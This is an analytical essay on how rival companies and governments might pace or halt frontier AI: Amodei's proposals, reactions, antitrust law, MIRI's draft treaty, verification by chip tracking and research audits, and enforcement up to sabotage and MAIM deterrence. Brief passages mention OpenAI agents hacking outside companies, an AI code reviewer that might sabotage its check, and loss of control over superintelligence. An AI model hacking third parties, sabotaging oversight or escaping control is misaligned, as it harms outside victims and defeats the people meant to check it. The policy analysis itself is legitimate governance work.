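2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
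3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step mostly concerns China, and Amodei divides it into four levels. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the first level is a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and the second is required testing of powerful models for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. The third level is a mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement, discussed in the next section. The fourth is a full pause, which he thinks is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to check.

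Rival governments can agree to prevent misuse more easily than they can agree to slow AI development. Neither gains much from letting amateurs make viruses with a chatbot, so each has reason to ban this whatever the other does. Limiting the speed of AI development, or pausing it, means giving up something valuable in the hope that the other side will too. The easier agreements could still build habits and contacts that help with the harder ones, but they wouldn't slow AI research by themselves.

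### Slowing down while widening the lead

Amodei wants democratic countries to slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at 6 to 7 months. If that is right, the US could gain only about half of even the shorter period he asks for, unless China slowed down too. He would therefore lengthen the lead by tightening controls on chip exports and strengthening protection against theft and distillation. The Indian Express reports that he thinks a longer lead over the next three to five years would create more room to negotiate limits later.

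In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express), the public policy writer Aditya Sinha applies the Leuven model to this plan and calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document". Amodei assumes that the laggard will keep racing and tries to stop it from catching up. Sinha replies that in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips doesn't increase that fear. The model's formulas support him, because the laggard's threshold for joining a pause rises as it falls further behind, approaching 4.2 in the winner-takes-all case.

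A longer lead is still useful to the US in the meantime. It gives American companies more months to slow down alone, and a rival with no realistic chance of winning is less dangerous while it races. But it also makes an agreement somewhat less likely, and Amodei's plan would be stronger if it did more to persuade Beijing of the danger. Sinha counts three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with China.

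*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions how large the prize for winning the AI race is. Amodei writes that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could come to "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained crews as well as AI, and one country might have the better model while the other uses AI in more places. If he is right, W is well below 1 and a joint pause is easier to reach than either government assumes. His argument is weaker for superintelligence, which might make up for shortages of everything else, though he doubts that any government would still control such a system.

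He also worries that an overwhelming American lead would make China think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed US companies were close to human-level AI.

### How rivals and governments answered

The other leading companies answered Amodei within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to give evaluators the same access, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

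In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what was so difficult about coordination when Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all said that AI was a huge risk. Her question looks stronger after September, when the four agreed publicly in a single day. But they agreed only on a direction. Sinha points out that none of the three who endorsed the essay named a rate, so nobody had taken the harder step of promising to train anything later or with less computing.

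Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, since customers won't buy a dangerous product. If that incentive were strong enough, each company would slow down out of self-interest, without an agreement. The July attack doesn't fit this argument well, because OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies rather than its customers. Liability law could make a developer pay for that kind of harm, but only afterwards, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

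President Trump rejected the slowdown. Within three days of the essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. He also said that whoever wins AI wins, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary and the winner takes everything has a strong reason to race.

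The reaction in Beijing was hostile too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. Chinese officials could understandably read the proposal this way, since it calls for both an agreement with China and tighter chip controls against it.

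### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior officers of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, under the 308-word accord each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, give an internal team the power to check its safety work, submit to an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and none of its measures concerns slowing down.

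The commentary's main complaint is that the companies already did most of these things and had publicly asked for more. That is fair as far as pace is concerned, since the accord did not slow development at all. But the signers included Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had joined Musk in August in lobbying Trump against an industry self-regulator. Getting them to accept outside auditors was some progress, because a later agreement to slow down would need auditors inside every company.

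The accord originally had no deadlines either. In December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Amodei had already turned to legislation in his November essay.

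### Antitrust law

Even companies that trust one another may hesitate to stop together, because US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors to reduce output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that opponents could describe a joint slowdown as such an agreement, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. In the 20 and 25 percent case, stopping together is worth 6 and racing alone is worth 4, so an expected legal cost of more than 2 for each company would make racing the better choice again.

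Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to discuss it. But by October, AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

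Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, as saying that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any company with a concern and alluded to a 2014 policy that lets competitors share information about cyber threats. That policy covers technical warnings, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it, which is the question that matters for a stop.

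Antitrust specialists disagree about how a court would see such an agreement. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists look at whether output falls, not at the motive. He thinks the companies should have stressed shared safety protocols and presented later releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law protects the agreement because preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

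Clubic reports that several European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. To avoid repeating this, AI companies that agree on a minimum level of safety would have to leave every company free to exceed it.

Companies can reduce the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan beforehand. Congress could remove most of that risk by ordering the slowdown itself, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

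### The charge of self-interest

Both Anthropic and OpenAI had filed confidentially for stock market listings that summer, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused them of wanting a cartel. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he dared them to slow down before any law forced them to. If they refused, he wrote, their campaign would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it.

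The worry is reasonable, because if every powerful model needs an expensive certificate, a company with hundreds of safety staff can get one more easily than a start-up can. A limit on progress also tends to preserve the existing ranking of companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by a few companies with the same commercial interests "behind an antitrust waiver".

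Sacks's dare doesn't test sincerity very well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that wants everyone to slow down still loses by slowing down first, so its refusal proves nothing about its motives. Anthropic partly met the dare in November, when it delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

Some of the evidence is also hard to explain by self-interest. Sinha notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and that a company doesn't usually capture a regulator that is punishing it. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing, but Altman said OpenAI wouldn't list in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. His announcement disappointed investors and suggests that he expected shareholders to make slowing down harder. Prothom Alo explains that they might do so because each new capability helps justify the next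 funding round or share price.

Rivals don't need pure motives to make a useful agreement, since they are supposed to gain from it. The rules are a better guide to whether an agreement is useful than the character of the people asking for them. A limit on only the largest training runs restricts the leaders most and leaves small companies alone, while a certificate that every developer must buy burdens small companies most. The limit would be worth having even if the companies proposed it to make money.

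## What a halt would forbid and how it would be checked

Rivals who agree to halt AI development must also agree on which activities to end and how to check on each other. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that covers both. They call its numbers guesses, but readers can use them to work out where development could continue despite the halt and how long the halt would last.

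### Limits on training

Under the draft, every member country would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed when the treaty took effect. Without the second limit, developers could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many such models, so no treaty could take them out of use.

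For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show officials their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. They would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Officials could make exceptions to the limits for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The main limit is far below the computing used to train frontier models. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit, and even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took three times the limit. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train a replacement on the same scale. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

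### Banned research and who decides

A limit on computing does nothing about better methods, so the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across many scattered sites, which would help people avoid inspectors
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

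Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would stay legal.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, and at first its only members would be the US and China. A technical body under it would keep the approved list, classify research and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This arrangement would allow quick decisions and reflects who builds frontier AI, but countries such as France and India would have to accept limits that only the US and China could change.

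### Counting the chips and gathering them

Inspectors can check the limits on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Each country would have 120 days to find all these clusters, register them and gather them in declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

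Governments could start looking for AI chips through mandatory reporting and chip makers' sales records. Satellite images and electricity records would reveal the largest sites, since 100,000 H100 chips need 70 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 average American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips but may find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100. Their timetable allows two years for registering clusters of 16 chips, although the treaty text gives countries only 120 days.

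Chips missing from the records are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hidden site with 10,000 of them could reach the 10^24 limit in a little over a day, and could match Grok 4's training in about 19 months.

Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so they are poorly suited to secretly training a large new model. But they could reach the separate limit on modifying existing models in about 73 days, at least for models small enough to fit in their memory. The draft therefore restricts improving existing models less effectively than training new ones.

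New chips are easier to track than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Checking what the chips do

Owners could keep using registered chips to run existing models, so inspectors would have to tell this use, called inference, from training. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so inspectors could insist on slow connections between chips. They could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace inspectors' visits, but Scher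 and colleagues expect the devices to take two to five years to develop. If inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

The draft assumes that running existing models won't substantially advance AI research. That was reasonable in August 2025, but agents now do much of the work in OpenAI's research organisation. If agents like these kept running during a halt, inspectors would also need to know what they were working on.

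A ban on running a trained model is much harder to check than a ban on training one. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve this, because its owner couldn't prove to a rival that no copy remained. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. So a halt is much easier to check if it begins before anyone has trained a model that can do AI research by itself.

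### Inspections and whistleblowers

A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to give access within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the US and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let countries refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has yet requested one.

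A refusal would itself arouse suspicion, and the US and Chinese governments would still have their own spies and satellites. Even so, the draft is weakest in checking these two countries. They most need strong checks because they are the most able to run a secret project, and each would want more than the other's word.

Whistleblowers could make up for some of this. Under the draft, no employment contract could stop people from reporting violations, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If a secret project employed 200 people, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year would be 87 percent. For a team of ten, it would be 10 percent. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff.

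Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing. They are less sure how well it would catch secret projects, and they worry that inspections could leak commercial and military secrets. The plan also lets countries keep their chips, so one could leave the treaty and quickly resume development. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, Scher and colleagues think a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI in the meantime.

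### Why a limit on computing weakens

Like Aguirre's limits, the draft's limit on training weakens as methods improve. If training efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years from the start would achieve what initially took 243 times as much computing (3^5). If limits on research held the gain to 1.3 times a year, the multiple would be about 3.7 (1.3^5).

The draft's threefold figure comes from older models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the underlying study, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In that study, the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a confidence interval from about 1.8 to 6.3. More recent estimates tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain at several times a year, possibly ten or more,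 and notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate.

The 60-fold figure tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability. It may be so high partly because developers of later models can learn from the models that reached that level first. They could still do so during a halt, because the stronger models would remain in use.

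| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after 5 years | Years until a run of 10^24 FLOP matches one of 5 × 10^26 at the start | Years until the 16-chip limit must fall to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4 times | 24 | 10.6 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 60 times | 780 million times | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The third column uses the computing that went into Grok 4. The last column shows what happens if officials keep lowering the limits to match the gains. If the gains are threefold each year, officials would have to start tracking individual H100s after two and a half years, and ordinary computers some time later. A 60-fold gain surely couldn't continue for five years, but 18 months of it would undo the limit.

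A halt might slow these gains even without a ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as models get larger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test. If future advances are similar, a limit on computing would also limit research, and assuming a threefold gain each year would be too pessimistic.

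But a halt can't rely on that. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress may come from better training data, which people could keep collecting. A single discovery could also use up years of margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate.

### Checking the research itself

Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, examined how to enforce a research ban in a paper published in June 2026. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods for use against secret government projects, known AI companies and rogue academics. Some of the main ones are:

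| Method | Existing parallel | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers | The US securities regulator has paid them over $2 billion since 2010 | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Placing auditors inside companies | US nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978 | Auditors see only the companies they know about |
| Having AI review all research code | Programmers use similar tools to find bugs | People might trick the reviewing AI, or it might sabotage the check |
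| Checking training runs for new methods | Arms treaties required countries to share missile test data | Hidden clusters escape the check |
| Scanning what people ask AI models to do | AI companies already look for misuse | It works only if it covers nearly every chip |
| Letting chips run only approved models | Film and software companies use copy protection | Copy protection has a poor record |

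Small experiments are the hardest to find. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of these innovations using fewer than eight H100s, and the draft treaty would leave clusters of 16 unregistered. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Checking large training runs for new methods would catch some violators at that stage.

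A ban would also deter most researchers and investors, because they don't want to commit crimes. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. If efficiency gains slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would fall to at most about 1.12 times (3^0.1). Holding the gain to 1.3 times would require cutting effort to about 24 percent of its earlier level.

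AI agents could make secret projects harder to detect. A secret project now needs both chips and rare human experts, who might talk or whose absence might be noticed. Once AI can do the research, the project would need only chips. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban overall.

The methods differ greatly in how soon they could be used and how intrusive they would be. Governments could set up whistleblower channels and interviews quickly, while methods for checking what chips are doing still need a lot of development. Monitoring software on researchers' computers would be intrusive even if it worked. Scher warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress lawful research.

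### Free inquiry and the boundary of the ban

The draft would make it illegal to publish or teach certain ideas, which few democracies do outside weapons research. The closest precedent is the US "born secret" rule of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the start, even if a private citizen discovers it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated free speech. An AI ban would raise the same question in a much more open field, whose top conferences attract about 70,000 people.

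Defining what to ban is also hard. The draft restricts methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", but researchers often can't tell in advance whether a method will do that. A better way to train a model on medical scans might also work on text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helps make models do what people want but also makes them more useful. Safety researchers would need to keep doing work of this kind during a halt.

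Suppose researchers submit 1,000 projects for review, of which 20 are of the banned kind, and officials judge 95 percent of each group correctly. They would stop 19 of the 20 banned projects but also 49 lawful ones, so most of the work they blocked would be harmless. Cautious researchers would also avoid lawful work that resembled the banned kind. The technical body could answer questions about borderline cases, but that would help only if it answered quickly.

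Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that if methods keep improving, governments will eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which would intrude on far more people than a research ban affecting some thousands of specialists. This is a good argument for restricting research during a halt of five years or more. For a one-year halt, governments could leave research alone and set the training limit three to ten times lower to allow for better methods.

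### Limiting speed instead of level

Amodei opposes a halt, but in his November 2026 essay he asks for a law against full recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

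The wait limits how often a better model can start being used for AI research. A 90-day wait would allow at most four new models a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day wait that Anthropic now imposes on itself. If each new model made research 20 percent faster, four would roughly double its speed, while 26 would make it more than 100 times faster. A longer wait would therefore make a large difference once training became quick.

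But a speed limit doesn't create a safe stopping point. The previous model can keep doing research during the wait, and capability will eventually pass any given level. Amodei would also let an agency block models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on computing, but proposes no values for the thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that US Representative Greg Casar wants to go further and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects instead that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator honest, in remarks relayed by Freedom Bunker.

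To enforce the wait, inspectors would need to know when a company finished training a model, how much better it was than the last one, and what the company then used it for. A company could avoid the rule by training ten models, each 10 percent better than the one before. Each might fall short of "much more capable", but the last would be 2.6 times as good as the model the company started with. Staff could also describe capability research as safety work, and some work is both.

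Only people inside the company could resolve this. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz thinks companies still give evaluators less than employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Why speed is hard to observe

Inspectors can count missiles or chips in one visit, but to find the speed of AI progress they have to measure capability at least twice, and both measurements are uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times to 1.9 times in about six weeks, as more models came into the data. METR (2026) adds that acceleration becomes visible only after a model has the new capabilities. By then, a country that had agreed to a speed limit might already have broken it.

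Even a full count of Anthropic's chips wouldn't have revealed the doubling in its pace of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration.

OpenAI has proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. It would reflect better methods as well as more computing. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. The same loss can therefore mean different things at different companies, which makes the measure hard to use in a law.

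A government could instead limit inputs, for example by freezing the computing allowed for each training run. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency triples each year, the combined gain is 15-fold a year. A freeze would leave only the threefold gain from efficiency, so progress would continue at about 40 percent of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, progress would continue at almost 60 percent of its former pace.

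That is the result if everyone obeys, but companies could evade the limit by splitting a training run across small sites, renting unregistered chips abroad, or giving models more computing power when they work on a problem. To prevent this, inspectors would need to monitor chips about as closely as they would in a halt. Barnett also concludes that slowing AI takes largely the same monitoring as stopping it.

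A speed limit between rival countries may be harder to check than a halt. Any large new training run violates a halt, but inspectors enforcing a speed limit must decide whether each run exceeds it. A speed limit makes more sense within one country, where a government can demand records and question staff. It also sacrifices fewer benefits than a halt, so it may be easier to pass.

### The test-ban precedent

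In 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons.

A first AI agreement could follow this example by banning only what countries can already observe. It might prohibit the largest training runs and require countries to declare every site with more than 10,000 AI chips, without restricting small clusters or research. Countries could check compliance mostly with satellites, electricity records and a modest number of inspectors. Governments wouldn't have to define banned ideas or monitor researchers, so they could probably agree on it much sooner than on the full draft.

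Unrestricted AI research differs from underground nuclear testing in one important way, because it would steadily shrink the training runs that inspectors need to find. Underground tests helped countries build better weapons, but they didn't make atmospheric tests any harder to detect. A partial ban on AI development would therefore work only temporarily, and governments would have to use that time to develop ways of checking the research it left unrestricted. The nuclear powers took 11 years to get from their first treaty to a limit on underground tests. If AI training became three times as efficient every year for that long, the same training result would need about 177,000 times less computing.

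## Dealing with those who refuse or cheat

A single country that stays outside a halt can make it fail. That country might train a dangerous model itself, take in researchers whose work has become illegal at home, or keep improving training methods until even a small cluster is enough to train a dangerous model. In a post about such countries, MIRI's governance team adds that companies there could undercut the ones that obey the rules, which would give other companies a reason to lobby against joining. Members of the agreement can respond with rewards, chip controls, sanctions, sabotage or force.

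### Rewards, chip controls and sanctions

The mildest response is to reward countries for joining. Under MIRI's plan, members could use the coalition's supervised computing for beneficial purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain, in which countries that give up the bomb get help with civilian nuclear power. About 190 countries belong to it, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. Rewards seem to work best on countries that didn't badly want the dangerous technology. They carry almost no risk of escalation, and because the chips would stay in members' data centres, the coalition could cut off anyone who misused them.

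Members can also refuse to sell chips to outsiders. Besides the bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. MIRI thinks that if the US, China and their close allies all joined, no outsider could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. A country with only 1,000 H100s would need about 16 years to match the computing that went into Grok 4.

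To stop smuggling, governments have to know where each chip is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes requiring a licence that names each chip's buyer and any planned transfer, and sending officers to check that the chips are where they should be. (Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is the former chief of Google, and Alexandr Wang is Meta's AI chief.) New firmware could let a chip estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down in the wrong country. Chips might also need regular permission to keep running, so that smuggled ones could be disabled like stolen iPhones.

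Existing US export controls on AI chips have had mixed results. They have probably contributed to the large American advantage in computing, but smugglers have still taken at least 100,000 H100s into China. Controls also encourage the target country to build its own chip industry, as China is trying to do. However, they are much less likely than an attack to start a war.

MIRI expects an outside country's existing chips to wear out, but better training methods could more than offset the losses. If a tenth of the chips fail each year, 59 percent remain after five years. If training efficiency also triples annually, each remaining chip can do the work of 243 chips at the original efficiency (3^5), giving the country about 143 times its original capacity (0.59 × 243). Even if efficiency rose only 1.3 times a year, the country would have about twice its original capacity. Chip controls therefore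 gain time, but how much depends on whether new methods reach outsiders.

Researchers take their knowledge of methods with them when they move, so the draft treaty's research ban would also apply to members' citizens abroad. Those who moved to continue banned work would risk arrest. The coalition would also fund safer work for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive to recruit for banned work.

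Sanctions put pressure on the rest of a country's economy. Members could ban the country's AI services, restrict trade and refuse visas. MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite crippling sanctions. Sanctions probably work better on countries that depend on trade with the US or China, as most countries with many AI chips do. But they work slowly, which is a serious weakness if the target is months from a dangerous model.

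### Sabotage and force

Governments have often sabotaged each other's weapons programmes. The Allies attacked Nazi Germany's nuclear project, and the US and Israel used a computer worm called Stuxnet to destroy Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

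AI projects may recover from sabotage faster than centrifuge plants do. Developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved copy of the model if something goes wrong. If each successful attack sets a project back ten days, one attack a month slows it by a third and three a month stop it. Developers may also learn from each attack how to block the method used. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher ask whether saboteurs would eventually run out of methods.

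Force is the last resort. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The draft treaty's responses escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling hardware, and they apply to members as well as outsiders. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help disable its chip clusters, and others could still act against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence.

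Large data centres are easy to hit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that no one can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that building underground would take three to five times as long. The difficulty is that a strike could start a war. Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a strike would stop it half the time, and there is a 60 percent chance that the intelligence about it is right. The strike then removes 6 percentage points of risk. That might justify attacking a weak country, but not a nuclear power if the attack had a 10 percent chance of starting an equally terrible war.

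### Barnett and Scher's four scenarios

How often governments would need these harsher measures depends on the wider arrangement. Barnett and Scher describe four:

- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand, and later use them.
- **US national project.** The US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
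- **Light touch.** Private companies carry on with little government involvement, much as they did in 2025.
- **Threat of sabotage.** Countries hold AI back by threatening to disrupt one another's projects.

Their ratings of the risks are judgements, not measurements:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
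| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They reject a light-touch approach because companies would race and dangerous models would spread, while defences against threats such as engineered viruses would probably lag behind. They also doubt it would last, since governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces.

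A national project would limit the spread of models, but it would have to do seven difficult things, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, aligning its AI and preventing a power grab by its own leaders. Even if it had a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each one, given success at the ones before it, it would have only a 48 percent chance of succeeding at all seven.

Threatening sabotage requires less cooperation, but it could escalate into war. It also leaves the danger that two countries might rush to build superintelligence for the money, even if they trusted each other not to seek dominance.

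Barnett and Scher consider a halt the only acceptable choice, although they call it hard to implement and not a complete strategy. Their comparison is somewhat generous to it. They rate its risk of war as low, which makes sense if the most powerful countries have joined, but enforcing a halt against one of them would carry much of the risk they assign to sabotage.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

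Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already heading toward the fourth scenario, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that sees a rival close to superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival, because the rival might use the AI to dominate it or might lose control of the AI. They expect that government to try to disable the rival's project. If every government expects this, none has much reason to start one.

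The government would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, then bomb the data centre itself or threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep the conflict from escalating too far, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They think voluntary moratoriums are unrealistic, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one and no treaty works without verification and the threat of force.

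#### Can governments see enough?

Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence works only if a country can detect a dangerous project and respond before it succeeds. Suppose spies take three weeks to notice the project, leaders take two weeks to decide and the attack takes one. That six-week response is fast enough to stop a project that needs two months to reach superintelligence, but not one that needs only a month. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold also worries that dangerous projects could be hard to detect and that sudden advances could catch governments off guard.

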